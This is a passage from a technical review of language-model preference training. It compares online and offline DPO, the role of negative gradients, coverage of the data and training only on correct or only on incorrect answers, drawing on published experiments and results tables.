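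Training can fail in a similar way when the chosen and rejected responses are both high quality. Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer a 72-billion-parameter model's responses over those of 32- or 14-billion-parameter models from the same family, and it performed worse than before training. Both the chosen and the rejected responses became less likely. Geng and colleagues suspect that this suppressed good behaviour, because even the rejected responses were much better than the 8-billion-parameter model's own.

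### Attempts to stabilise self-play

As SPIN's policy approaches the data, the difference between preferred and rejected responses shrinks and training can become unstable. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) replaces the reference policy with a mixture of the previous policy and the original model to reduce drift over repeated iterations. *SPACE* (2025) uses a noise-contrastive loss that treats the real and generated responses separately.

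*Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) adds responses from earlier iterations, which still differ from the data after the newest ones come to resemble it. It also replaces the reference policy in the reward with an entropy constraint, so that training rewards the same quantity that governs generation. The method outperformed supervised fine-tuning with a quarter of the annotated data, but its preferred responses remain fixed.

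## When the best responses are unlikely under the starting model

If mode-seeking methods work by moving probability quickly, they should help most when a lot of probability has to move. Tajwar and colleagues tested this by changing the position of the reward peak (the responses that the reward function scores highest), so that the reference policy often produced these responses in some tasks and rarely in others.

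### A bandit with two possible peaks

The simplest test is a bandit problem, in which the policy makes one choice, receives a reward and starts again. Here the choice is a response of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100, numbered 0 to 99. The policy is a tiny transformer that starts out favouring tokens near 15. Each token a earns

exp(−((a − peak) / 10)²)

and the response earns the average over its ten tokens. One version puts the peak at token 20, close to the policy's favourites, and the other puts it at 70.

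The formula for the reference policy makes token 15 between eight and nine times as likely as token 70. This difference compounds across the tokens in a response, so a response of ten 70s is about two billion times less likely than a response of ten 15s.

Tajwar and colleagues varied freshness by changing how often they collected new samples while training with online best-of-10 on a fixed total number of samples. Small batches from recent policies gave faster learning and higher reward with both peaks. Stale samples did much less harm when the peak was at 20.

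To study the negative gradient, they switched to a fixed dataset drawn from the reference policy. IPO reached a better policy than two positive-only methods, best-of-10 and reward-weighted regression. Adding a term to best-of-10 that lowers the probability of the nine losing responses nearly closed the gap to IPO. They had to turn this term off for responses below a chosen probability to keep training stable. With the peak at 20, IPO's lead over the best positive-only method was smaller, but the added term still helped best-of-10 considerably. In a simpler version with one-token responses, plain best-of-10 beat IPO when the peak was near.

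Combining the two, by running IPO on fresh pairs, beat offline IPO with both peaks.

### Rewarding a language model for length

The next experiments used real language models with an artificial goal, so that Tajwar and colleagues could measure success exactly. The online methods saw only a reward model trained on preference pairs. There were three tasks:

- **Shortest response.** The shorter response in each pair is preferred. Very short responses are rare under the reference policy.
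- **Average length.** The preferred response is the one closer to 203, the average length in the dataset, so the peak is where the policy already is.
- **Shortest response, skewed data.** The goal is again the shortest response, but 95% of the responses in the preference data are cut to a short random length. The data now cover the peak but look unlike the policy's own output.

The freshness experiments used PPO with batches of 64 to 256 responses and updated the model on 64 at a time. With a batch of 256, the last update uses responses generated three updates earlier. Smaller batches produced shorter responses in both shortest-response tasks, and the differences in the reward model's score were larger with the skewed data. Batch size made little difference in the average-length task. REINFORCE and online reward-weighted regression followed the same pattern, apart from some unstable runs.

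Some reuse of samples did no harm, and sometimes it helped. In the first task, PPO did about as well with eight passes over each batch as with one, probably because clipping removes samples that have become too old. Online best-of-N improved with two passes but got worse with many more.

The test of the negative gradient compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, both on fixed data. DPO did much better in the two shortest-response tasks and about the same in the average-length task. DPO on fresh pairs did best in the first two tasks and no better than the other methods in the third.

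The table gives the final results for the tasks with a distant peak. The contrastive loss is IPO in the bandit task and DPO in the length tasks, where lower numbers are better.

| Method | Fresh samples? | Negative gradient? | Bandit reward | Shortest response | Shortest, skewed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO or IPO | No | Yes | 0.82 | 1.0 | 11.8 |
| Online reward-weighted regression | Yes | No | 0.88 | 65.5 | 15.8 |
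| PPO | Yes | Yes | 0.92 | 20.5 | 15.8 |
| Online DPO or IPO | Yes | Yes | 0.92 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

These results don't rank the two factors consistently. In the bandit, using only fresh samples worked better than using only a negative gradient. In the shortest-response task, offline DPO easily beat both PPO and reward-weighted regression, and fresh samples only made DPO faster (0.4 hours instead of 1.3). With skewed data, offline DPO stopped improving after 0.12 hours, while online DPO took 0.4 hours and learned to write nothing, which is the correct answer to this artificial task. The other three results in that column have spreads of 9 to 14, so they are hard to tell apart.

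PPO also has both ingredients, yet it performed much worse than online DPO in the length tasks. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that a contrastive loss gives a stronger and less noisy signal from the same samples. If so, performance depends partly on how a method uses its negative gradient.

### How training reaches a response it never samples

These experiments are in tension with the accompanying theory, which makes mode-seeking look poorly suited to reaching a distant peak. The reverse KL update is proportional to a response's current probability, so it should be tiny for a very unlikely peak. For example, if a response has a target probability of 90% and a current probability of 0.01%, one step with a learning rate of 1 raises its logit by 0.90 under forward KL and by about 0.001 under reverse KL.

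Part of the answer is that positive-only training on a fixed dataset doesn't get the large forward KL push either, because nobody can sample from the target policy. Offline best-of-10 trains on the best of ten samples from the reference policy. A response with a probability of 0.01% appears among ten samples about 0.1% of the time, so a policy that matched this data exactly would make it at most ten times as likely. Online best-of-10 can repeat the process, and if each round matched its data exactly, the probability could rise from 0.01% to 0.1%, 1%, 9.5%, 63% and nearly 100%. The first rounds raise the probability only slightly, and they need enough samples for the response to appear at all.

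The more important reason is that the policy can reach the best responses gradually. The theory gives every response its own logit, but in a network many responses depend on the same parameters, and each parameter's update sums the gradients from every sample.

If a policy's response lengths follow a bell curve with an average of 200 tokens and a standard deviation of 30, only about one response in eight billion has 10 tokens or fewer. If the reward is 1 for those responses and 0 for the rest, no realistic batch contains a success, so the policy has nothing to learn from. If the reward is instead minus the length, those responses are just as rare at the start, but every batch contains some responses that are shorter than others, and training can lower the average. Each token removed raises the reward by the same amount, so the push to shorten responses is as strong at an average of 200 as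 at 100. If each step lowers the average by 5 tokens, it reaches 10 in 38 steps.

The experiments all had rewards of the second kind. In the bandit, at least three in ten of the reference policy's responses contain a token within ten places of 70, and each such token earns partial credit. Offline DPO probably reached a length of 1.0 in a similar way. The shorter response is preferred in every pair, and the parameters that control when to stop are shared across positions and prompts, so what the model learns can generalise to lengths that are absent from the data. DPO's loss also keeps falling as the gap between the two responses widens, so DPO doesn't have the tenfold limit that offline best-of-10 has.

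### When it cannot get there

*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) gives a general condition for failure. If the rewards of the policy's own responses to a prompt have a small standard deviation, the expected gradient for that prompt is close to zero, however far the policy is from the best possible reward. In the earlier example with one correct response of probability p, the average push was p(1 − p), which is about one in a million when p is one in a million.

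PPO has the same problem. Using Adam, the standard optimiser, does not help much because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch. The prompts with varied rewards still determine nearly all of the update, so the model makes little progress on the prompts where every response fails.

Training can also fail to reach the highest-reward responses when rewards do vary. If the responses between the policy's current output and those responses score worse than what it already writes, small updates move it back toward its starting point. Errors in the reward model can have the same effect, because the policy has to pass through responses that may be unlike any in the preference data. The skewed-data task avoids such errors because short responses make up most of its data. Tajwar and colleagues therefore say that reaching distant high-reward responses in practice requires preference data with broader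 coverage than the reference policy.

### What coverage adds

Coverage is how well the data represent good responses. One measure of it is the largest value of π(y)/π_ref(y) over all responses y, where π is the policy of interest and π_ref is the reference policy that generates the data. If a good policy gives some response half the time and the reference policy gives it 0.5% of the time, the largest ratio is at least 100.

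*The Importance of Online Data* proves that DPO and similar offline methods need global coverage to guarantee a good policy, while online reinforcement learning needs only local coverage. Both conditions limit the ratio between the probability a policy gives a response and the probability the reference policy gives it. Global coverage requires the limit to hold for every possible policy, and local coverage only for policies within a limited reverse KL of the reference policy.

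Suppose the dataset contains responses A and B but never C. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's, so it is the same for a policy that gives A 90% of the time and B 10% as for one that gives A 9%, B 1% and C 90%. An online method would sample C from the second policy, and the KL penalty would then penalise the policy for producing it. The paper's method, HyPO, runs DPO on the fixed pairs and applies a KL penalty to fresh, unscored samples. It beat DPO at summarising Reddit posts and on general chat tests. Some of the value of fresh samples therefore comes from keeping the policy near responses that the data cover, which requires no new information about which responses are better.

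Kim and colleagues, who argue that coverage improves with each round of online DPO, compare how many labelled pairs offline and online training need to get within a distance ε of the target's parameters. Let C be the coverage number of the starting policy (higher is worse) and R a limit on how far away the target can be. Leaving out constants and some logarithms,

offline: C / ε²

online, per round: the larger of C and R² / ε², for about log(R/ε) rounds

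With C = 10,000, R = 9 and ε = 0.1, offline training needs about a million pairs. Online training needs about 10,000 per round for four or five rounds, or roughly 45,000 in all. Poor coverage increases the number of pairs the offline learner needs for every gain in precision, whereas the online learner soon has a policy with better coverage.

Both still need about C pairs before they learn anything useful. If good responses are one in a billion, switching to fresh samples still requires something like a billion samples. Kim and colleagues propose mixing the policy's samples half and half with a fixed set designed to cover all the relevant differences between responses. In their theory, this removes the dependence on C and needs only two rounds. The proofs for DPO assume a simple model in which the log-probabilities depend linearly on known features of each response, so designing such a set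 for a real language model would be much harder.

The theory also assumes that the same labeller defines the target and judges every new batch. If a reward model trained on the original pairs scores the new batches instead, the policy converges to that model's preferences, including its mistakes. So the theory doesn't fully explain why online training helps without new human labels.

In an experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 32.0% to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% over three rounds of online DPO. Three passes of offline DPO reached 41.3%. Both methods use the same loss, so the difference has to come from the data.

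### When a fixed dataset beats fresh samples

Fresh samples don't always give better results than fixed ones. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained several models with two rounds of DPO and tried every combination of fixed and fresh pairs. The fixed pairs came from UltraFeedback and contained responses written by various other models. For the fresh pairs, the current policy wrote two responses to each of the same prompts. A small preference model, PairRM, labelled both kinds.

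The table shows how much one round of training changed the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate. The "own responses preferred" column is the share of comparisons, made before that round, in which PairRM ranked the policy's response above one from the dataset.

| Starting point | Win rate | Own responses preferred | Gain from fixed pairs | Gain from fresh pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 62% | +3.1 | +9.5 |
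| … after a fixed round | 27.7 | 66% | +0.1 | +12.8 |
| … after a fresh round | 34.0 | 69% | +2.3 | +10.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, fine-tuned only | 8.1 | 40% | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| … after a fixed round | 20.8 | 66% | +3.0 | +12.5 |
| … after a fresh round | 13.7 | 58% | +8.5 | +5.5 |
| Phi-2, fine-tuned only | 5.8 | 23% | +0.2 | −1.6 |
| … after a fixed round | 6.0 | 25% | +0.5 | −1.1 |
| … after a fresh round | 4.2 | 23% | +1.5 | +1.3 |

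In the first round, fresh pairs were about three times as effective as fixed ones for Llama-3 but only 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr. The order of rounds also mattered for Zephyr, which reached 33.3 with a fixed round followed by a fresh one but only 19.2 with two fresh rounds. Every run used DPO, so the presence of a negative gradient can't explain these differences.

Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing training into two stages. In the "preference injection" stage, the policy rarely writes good responses and needs varied examples of what people prefer. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, it already writes fairly good responses, and higher-quality pairs help more. Llama-3, which had already been through preference training, started in the second stage. Zephyr moved into it after one round of training on the fixed pairs, and Phi-2 never reached the second stage.

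To separate these properties from on-policy sampling, they trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama-3, which were off-policy for Zephyr but better and less varied than the UltraFeedback responses. Training the original Zephyr model on these pairs added 5.4 points, about the same as training it on its own samples. After a fixed round, the Llama-3 pairs added 8.6 points, compared with 12.5 for Zephyr's own samples and 3.0 for more UltraFeedback data.

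This supports the idea that what a model needs changes during training. It is weaker evidence about diversity, because quality changed at the same time. The measure of diversity is also odd. It is the difference between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, which is a poor measure of the range of responses in the dataset. The four-point lead of Zephyr's own samples over Llama-3's in the second round appears only after adjusting for length, since the unadjusted win rates were practically equal, at 36.9 and 37.0.

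Tajwar and colleagues found fresh samples most useful when the policy was far from the peak. The Zephyr result seems to contradict this, probably because the fixed data contained different kinds of response. In the bandit, the fixed data came from the reference policy, so they covered good responses no better than fresh samples would have. Zephyr's fixed data came from other models, some much stronger, and included kinds of response that Zephyr seldom wrote. Zephyr's answers more than doubled in length after the fixed round. Online DPO still did better on the skewed-data task, which also had fixed data near the peak, but there the reward model had learned from those data and the policy could improve in small steps.

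### Finding out which case applies

The comparison in the table can serve as a test before training. The developer samples responses from the current policy, has a preference model compare them with the dataset's responses to the same prompts, and uses fresh pairs if the policy wins more than half the time. Sun and colleagues used 2,000 prompts, which cost about 3% as much as one pass of DPO training. (Their printed formula for the score appears to have the two counts swapped, but the algorithm and the results fit this description.)

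With DPO, the test identified the better data in 14 of 15 cases across five models, although the two kinds of data differed by less than a point in several cases. The exception was Zephyr after a fresh round, where the policy won 58% of the comparisons but fixed pairs helped more. A second judge that adjusted for length preferred Zephyr's samples only 46% of the time, so the test's result can depend on the judge. The test also does not measure stability. When Sun and colleagues replaced DPO with SLiC-HF, Llama-3 passed the test after a fixed round but then collapsed from 28.9 to 12.7 when trained on fresh pairs.

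The test compares two sources of data, but it doesn't show whether the policy can improve on its own samples. For that, a developer can draw many responses per prompt and look at the spread of their rewards. If the best of 50 is clearly better than the average, training has something to build on. Combining the two checks gives roughly these cases:

| The policy's own samples | What to try first |
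|---|---|
| Already score close to the best known responses | Offline training, perhaps only supervised fine-tuning |
| Vary in reward and usually beat the dataset's responses | A contrastive loss on fresh pairs |
| Usually lose to the dataset's responses | DPO on the dataset, then test again |
| Nearly all get the same low reward, and the dataset has nothing better | New demonstrations, easier prompts or a reward that gives partial credit |

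In general chat, it may be uncommon for the best responses to be likely under the starting model. Tajwar and colleagues cite evidence that preference labels tend to favour much longer responses, so the highest-reward responses are some way from what a newly fine-tuned model usually writes.

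## Experiments that vary sampling and loss separately

Separating the effect of fresh samples from that of the negative gradient takes four training runs:

| | Fixed dataset | Fresh samples |
|---|---|---|
| Positive-only | Supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses | Online best-of-2 |
| With a negative gradient | Offline DPO | Online DPO |

The difference between the rows measures the effect of the negative gradient, and the difference between the columns measures the effect of fresh samples. With all four runs, researchers can also check for an interaction, meaning that the benefit of one depends on the other.

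The SLiC-HF experiment on Reddit summaries came close to this design in 2023, though without truly fresh samples. The rejected summaries helped more on the fixed dataset (31 points) than on the model's own samples (21 points), partly because a model that already wins 65% of its comparisons has less room to gain. The two gains are 1.5 and 1.2 in log-odds, the scale of rewards in the Bradley-Terry model.

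Ideally, the four runs would share a starting model, a set of prompts, a labeller and a judge. With a shared learning rate, however, online DPO could win just by moving faster, since its first step is on average twice as large as that of online best-of-2. Researchers can deal with this by tuning each run separately or by comparing policies at an equal distance from the reference policy.

### Full-scale runs with a gold reward model

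Besides the bandit and length tasks, Tajwar and colleagues ran experiments on ordinary instructions, using a "gold" reward model in place of human raters. On AlpacaFarm, Pythia-1.4B generated two responses to each prompt, and the gold model picked the better one. The gold model also scored the trained policies.

The freshness experiment varied the batch size, as in the length tasks, for two methods: reward-weighted regression, which uses only positive coefficients, and REINFORCE, which also allows negative ones. Both methods reached lower gold reward with larger batches, where later updates use older responses. Fresh samples therefore helped with and without a negative gradient. The experiment covers a narrow range, because even the oldest responses came from a fairly recent version of the policy. It also can't isolate the effect of the negative gradient, because the two methods compute coefficients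 from rewards using different formulas.

One test of the negative gradient compared offline DPO with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses. DPO raised the average gold reward more than supervised fine-tuning did on AlpacaFarm, and much more in a second experiment with Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback. The AlpacaFarm pairs came from the starting model, while the UltraFeedback pairs came from other models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. DPO's advantage therefore didn't depend on the starting model having written the data.

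These results support the negative-gradient hypothesis for fixed data, but the two methods also have different target policies. If the starting model wrote both responses in every pair, supervised fine-tuning on the preferred ones can at best match the distribution of the better of two samples. Ignoring ties, that policy beats a sample from the starting model two-thirds of the time, and longer training on the same distribution can't raise that figure. DPO isn't limited this way, because its target policy depends on β and can lie much further from the starting model. The comparison therefore can't show whether DPO does better because it moves faster, as the mode-seeking account predicts, or because it has a more distant target. The two methods also aren't compared at equal KL divergence from the starting model.

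The evidence from Tajwar and colleagues that fresh samples and a contrastive loss work best together comes from the bandit and length tasks. Their full-scale runs did not test online DPO, which combines the two.

### Online and offline training at equal KL

Tang and colleagues changed the source of the responses while keeping the loss the same. They trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model on an existing dataset and used it to relabel every pair. In offline training, the policy was trained directly on these pairs. For online training, they trained a 770-million-parameter preference model on the same pairs and used it to judge the policy's new responses. The policies also had 770 million parameters. They scored each policy by how often the golden model preferred its responses to those of a fixed, strong policy.

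They compared policies at equal KL from the starting model. Win rates first rose, then fell as a policy moved further from that model and began to exploit errors in its judge or its data. With IPO as the loss, online training generally did better at a given KL and reached a higher peak on all four datasets. Its lead was larger on summarisation and helpfulness than on harmlessness and on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers.

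Two features of the setup favoured offline training. The offline labels came directly from the golden model, which also graded the results, while online training relied on a smaller and less accurate judge. Tang and colleagues also tried several learning rates, values of β and training lengths for the offline runs, but used only one configuration for the online runs, which earlier work had tuned on the summarisation task. Better labels and extra tuning therefore can't explain the online advantage.

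Equal KL is still an imperfect control, because two policies can have the same KL from the starting model even when one has moved towards better answers and the other has changed its style or moved probability to irrelevant text. The estimates were also noisy, because each used only one response to each of 256 prompts.

### Shuffling the online data

In online training, responses improve as the policy improves, and the policy trains on each response at a time when it is likely to write it. To separate these effects, Tang and colleagues saved every labelled pair from an online run. Replaying the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, apart from small numerical differences. They then trained a new policy on the same labelled pairs in shuffled order, so that the pairs no longer tracked the policy's current state.

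They also repeated the experiment with best-of-2. The comparisons came out as follows:

| Comparison | IPO | Best-of-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Online training against the original dataset | Online better on all four datasets | Online better on two of three |
| Online training against shuffled online data | Online better, except for a small difference on Chatbot Arena | About equal |

On Chatbot Arena, offline best-of-2 did at least as well as online best-of-2. Tang and colleagues suggest that imitating the preferred responses may be enough for that dataset.

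The two-thirds ceiling helps explain the best-of-2 results. The starting model had already trained on all the responses in the original pairs, so imitating the better one of each pair could improve it only a little. The shuffled data include responses from later, better policies, and imitating good responses can help even when they appear in the wrong order.

IPO has no such ceiling, and better responses alone helped it little, probably because the effect of its negative gradient depends on timing. If a pair from the end of the online run appears at the start of a shuffled run, IPO pushes down one of the responses even though both may be better than anything the policy currently writes. That response also consists of tokens to which the policy assigns low probability, which is when the squeezing effect is strongest. If a pair from the start of the online run appears near the end of the shuffled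 run, IPO pushes down a mistake the policy no longer makes.

Ordinary datasets have the same problem. Using 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts, Sun and colleagues compared the probabilities each starting policy gave to its own responses and to those in the dataset. The policy's own response was more probable in 84.3% to 96.5% of comparisons, depending on the model.

Tang and colleagues didn't measure what happened to the rejected responses, so this explanation is an inference. A simpler possibility is that best-of-2 changed the policy less over the run. Its early and late responses would then be more alike, and shuffling them would matter less.

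Sampling and loss interact, so the loss doesn't account for a fixed share of the online advantage. Fresh samples improved best-of-2 on two datasets, so the advantage doesn't require a negative gradient. But the order of the data mattered only with the contrastive loss. A negative gradient therefore seems to make sampling from the current policy more valuable, whereas under a simple version of the hypothesis it would replace fresh samples.

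The order of the training data may also matter less in larger models. As policies grew to as many as 11 billion parameters, the gap between online training and training on shuffled online data narrowed on two of three tasks. The gap between online training and training on the original dataset narrowed more slowly. The larger models also used smaller batches and fewer steps, so size was not the only difference.

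### The same DPO loss on different data

Swamy and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a negative gradient explains the online advantage. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the DPO loss in every run. The offline runs used human-labelled pairs. For the online runs, they first trained a reward model on those pairs, with the same size and fine-tuned starting point as the policy. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the summaries that the reward model ranked highest and lowest became the new pair.

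The learning rate, batch size, β and number of steps were the same in both cases. Swamy and colleagues also spent considerable effort tuning offline DPO, which scored well above previously reported results. The table gives their figures for the percentage of summaries that GPT-4o preferred to a human-written one, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
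| Supervised fine-tuning | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2 | |
| Online DPO from the fine-tuned model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO model | 59.3 | 59.4 |

When training started from the fine-tuned model, online data added about six points at both sizes. For the smaller model, offline DPO followed by online DPO beat two passes of offline DPO by seven points with the same number of steps. With 600 test posts, a single run has a standard error of about two points, but the six-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance because it appeared at both sizes.

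Since every run used DPO, the presence of a negative gradient can't explain these differences. The experiment doesn't show how much the negative gradient contributed to the improvement all the DPO runs shared. Offline DPO raised the smaller model's win rate by 23.5 points, but training only on the preferred summaries might have achieved part of that gain, and no run tested this.

The data also differed in more than freshness. Each online pair contained the best and worst of 25 summaries, so the preferred summary was probably better, and the gap between the two wider, than in the original dataset. The online labels came from a single reward model, which is likely to be more consistent than a group of human raters. The policy generated all the summaries before each online run began, so they were fully on-policy only for the first step. The comparison therefore measures the effect of replacing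 the original dataset with the model's own selected responses.

To check some of these differences, Swamy and colleagues ran an experiment in which the fine-tuned model also wrote the summary pairs for the offline dataset, and GPT-4o labelled them. Online DPO from the fine-tuned model then did no better than offline DPO. This suggests that much of the original gap came from who wrote the summaries, although the offline run now also had labels from GPT-4o, which judged the results. A further round of online DPO, with summaries from the offline DPO policy, still improved the win rate, so updated samples helped even when the fine-tuned model had written the original data.

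Adding prompts from the fine-tuning dataset nearly tripled the number of online pairs but barely changed the win rate.

The advantage disappeared on two altered tasks. When the model had to summarise each post in two words, another round of online DPO raised the win rate by about one point at most. Another round of online DPO brought no improvement when ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary, replaced the preference judge. An extra pass of offline DPO still raised the ROUGE-L score slightly, so the model had not reached its limit.

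Swamy and colleagues had predicted both results. On their account, online training helps when judging a response is simpler than writing one, which is not true of either altered task. A two-word summary is about as easy to write as to judge, and judging by ROUGE-L requires knowing the human-written text, which would also make it easy to write the best summary. The two-word result also fits the view that fresh samples help less when good responses are easy to reach. The online advantage appeared on some tasks and not others although the loss never changed, which is the important point for the negative-gradient hypothesis.

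### How often the samples need refreshing

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) removed another difference between online and offline data by always using responses from some version of the model being trained. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how often the copy that generated the responses received the trained model's latest parameters. The copy was never updated in the offline run. The same reward model ranked the responses to user requests in every run, and an automatic checker marked the answers to mathematics problems.

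The table gives the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, the Arena-Hard score from two judges, and accuracy on MATH500. The chat and mathematics results come from separately trained models.

| Generator updated | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, older GPT-4 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 21.3 | 27.8 | 32.0 | 47.4 |
| Never (offline DPO) | 38.3 | 38.2 | 39.4 | 53.7 |
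| Every 100 steps | | | | 58.9 |
| Every 10 steps | 59.4 | 43.0 | 61.1 | 57.2 |
| Every 5 steps | 60.7 | 49.8 | 58.5 | |
| Every step (online DPO) | 60.1 | 50.4 | 62.8 | 58.7 |
| Every step, with GRPO | 55.0 | 54.3 | 59.1 | 58.1 |

Online DPO beat offline DPO by 22 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 5 on MATH500. Both used the model's own responses and the same reward model, so neither who wrote the responses nor where the labels came from can explain the gap. On mathematics, updating the generator every 100 steps worked as well as updating it every step, but on the chat task, updating every 100 steps was too unstable to use. Tang and colleagues also found that the data could be slightly out of date. Performance held steady when they shuffled their online data slightly and fell only with heavier shuffling.

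The reference policy is a possible confound. Lanchantin and colleagues kept it fixed in some runs and updated it along with the generator in others. Updating the reference policy allows the trained policy to move further from its starting point at the same β, so some of the gain could come from a looser constraint. Responses to user requests also grew longer in the runs with updated generators, because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores. They adjusted for length when choosing which checkpoint to test.

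The size of the gap also depended on the judge. On Arena-Hard, updating every 10 steps beat offline DPO by 22 points with the older GPT-4 as judge and by 5 points with GPT-4o.

Changing the form of the loss mattered less than updating the generator. GRPO, which doesn't use pairs, performed similarly to online DPO. On mathematics, comparing every correct answer with every incorrect one made no substantial difference. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term on the preferred response, which is meant to keep that response from losing probability, didn't help either. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that, with fresh samples, the preferred responses were hardly losing probability anyway. All of these losses contain a negative gradient, so the experiment doesn't show how positive-only training would have performed.

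In the mathematics runs, the model's next-token predictions became much more concentrated with both DPO and GRPO whenever the generator received updates. The increase in concentration was smaller on user requests, although the gains over offline DPO were larger there. The size of the improvement therefore didn't increase with the degree of concentration, but the tasks and scores differ too much for a firm conclusion.

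A smaller experiment on counselling found a less consistent advantage for self-generated responses. *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025) used identical training settings to compare DPO on an existing dataset with DPO on pairs generated by the starting model and ranked by a reward model trained on the existing dataset. With Llama 3 at 3 billion parameters, the self-generated pairs gave consistently higher win rates against GPT-4o. At 8 billion, they only matched the best checkpoints from the existing dataset. Runs on the existing dataset improved and then got worse at both sizes, so the result depended partly on when training stopped.

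### Recent studies with positive-only and contrastive runs

Few recent studies include both positive-only and contrastive training on more than one source of responses. *CroCo* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) came close in an experiment on seven European languages. Each model wrote 64 responses to every prompt, and a reward model scored them. Supervised fine-tuning used the best response, while DPO paired it with one that scored about two standard deviations below the average. Another supervised run used responses from an existing instruction dataset, machine-translated where necessary. The table gives the average change on tests of reading, knowledge and language for models trained on all seven languages together.

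| Training | Source of responses | EuroLLM-9B | aya-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Existing dataset | −6.3 | −7.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the best of 64 | The model itself | 0.0 | −7.4 |
| DPO | The model itself | +0.4 | +0.1 |

Zhang and colleagues also ran DPO on responses that the model had not written, which reduced the benefit. Online training did no better than DPO on the fixed set of self-generated responses, whereas Lanchantin and colleagues found large gains from updating the generator.

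The table shows DPO doing much better than supervised fine-tuning, particularly for aya-3B, but the rejected responses may not explain the whole gap, because supervised fine-tuning used a learning rate 40 times as high. Training a model to imitate its own best responses should change it only modestly, yet aya-3B lost about as much that way as it did when trained on the existing dataset. This suggests that the size of the updates did much of the damage. The tests also measure how well the models kept their earlier abilities, not whether people would prefer their answers.

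For open-ended requests, Zhang and colleagues compared the DPO models with their starting models but did not test the supervised models. With Qwen3.6 as the judge, the DPO version of aya-3B won 55.5% to 66.3% of comparisons, depending on the language. With Magistral Small, another language model, as the judge, it won 47.4% to 54.9%, so the choice of judge alone can determine whether a method appears to help.

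*Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) compared training methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, using five automatic measures of image quality. Imitating preferred images through offline supervised fine-tuning beat offline DPO, a contrastive method, on four of the five. On HPSv2, which predicts human preferences, the fine-tuned model's images beat the original model's 80.7% of the time, compared with 69.8% for offline DPO. Online DPO did better than offline DPO, so the source of the images mattered even when the loss was the same. Diffusion models need a modified DPO loss because they generate images by gradually removing noise, so these results may not carry over to language models.

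## Training on only the correct or only the incorrect samples

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program marks each of the policy's answers right or wrong, as it can for mathematics problems with known answers. Researchers can then vary the sign of the updates by training on only the right answers, only the wrong ones, or both, while the policy keeps generating new answers.

### Pass@k and GRPO

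Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Suppose one policy always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem 30% of the time. The first has a higher pass@1, 50% compared with 30%. At pass@8, the first still scores 50%, but the second reaches 94%. Pass@1 measures ordinary accuracy, while pass@k at large k also depends on how varied the policy's answers are.

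GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If a share p of the group is right, each right answer gets the coefficient √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one gets −√(p/(1 − p)). With one right answer in eight, the coefficients are +2.65 and −0.38; with seven, they are +0.38 and −2.65. A group whose answers are all right or all wrong has no effect on training.

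### Learning from wrong answers alone

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) trained two Qwen models on the 7,500 problems of the MATH training set, sampling eight answers per problem. Positive sample reinforcement trains only on the right answers, with a coefficient of +1, and negative sample reinforcement trains only on the wrong ones, with a coefficient of −1. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in percent.

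| Training | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | AIME 2025, k = 256 | AMC23, k = 1 | AMC23, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

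Training on wrong answers alone raised pass@1 almost as much as GRPO did, although no update directly raised the probability of a right answer. At k = 256, its pass@k tied with the untrained model's on MATH and AMC23 and beat it on AIME 2025. Training on right answers alone also raised pass@1, but its pass@k had fallen below the untrained model's by the time k reached 4 on MATH, 8 on AMC23 and 16 on AIME 2025. The AIME lead at k = 256 is two problems out of 30, so the 5.7-point gap on MATH between training on wrong answers and training on right answers is better evidence.

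The other model, Qwen3-4B, can reason at length before answering or skip that step. Zhu and colleagues trained it with the reasoning mode off. Training on only wrong answers raised its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it scores with the mode on, while GRPO reached 93.9%. Training on only right answers brought no improvement and lowered pass@k on MATH and AMC23. Because the model already had the ability, the experiment shows that negative updates can bring out an existing skill but doesn't show that they can teach a new one.

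### Why the sign makes a difference

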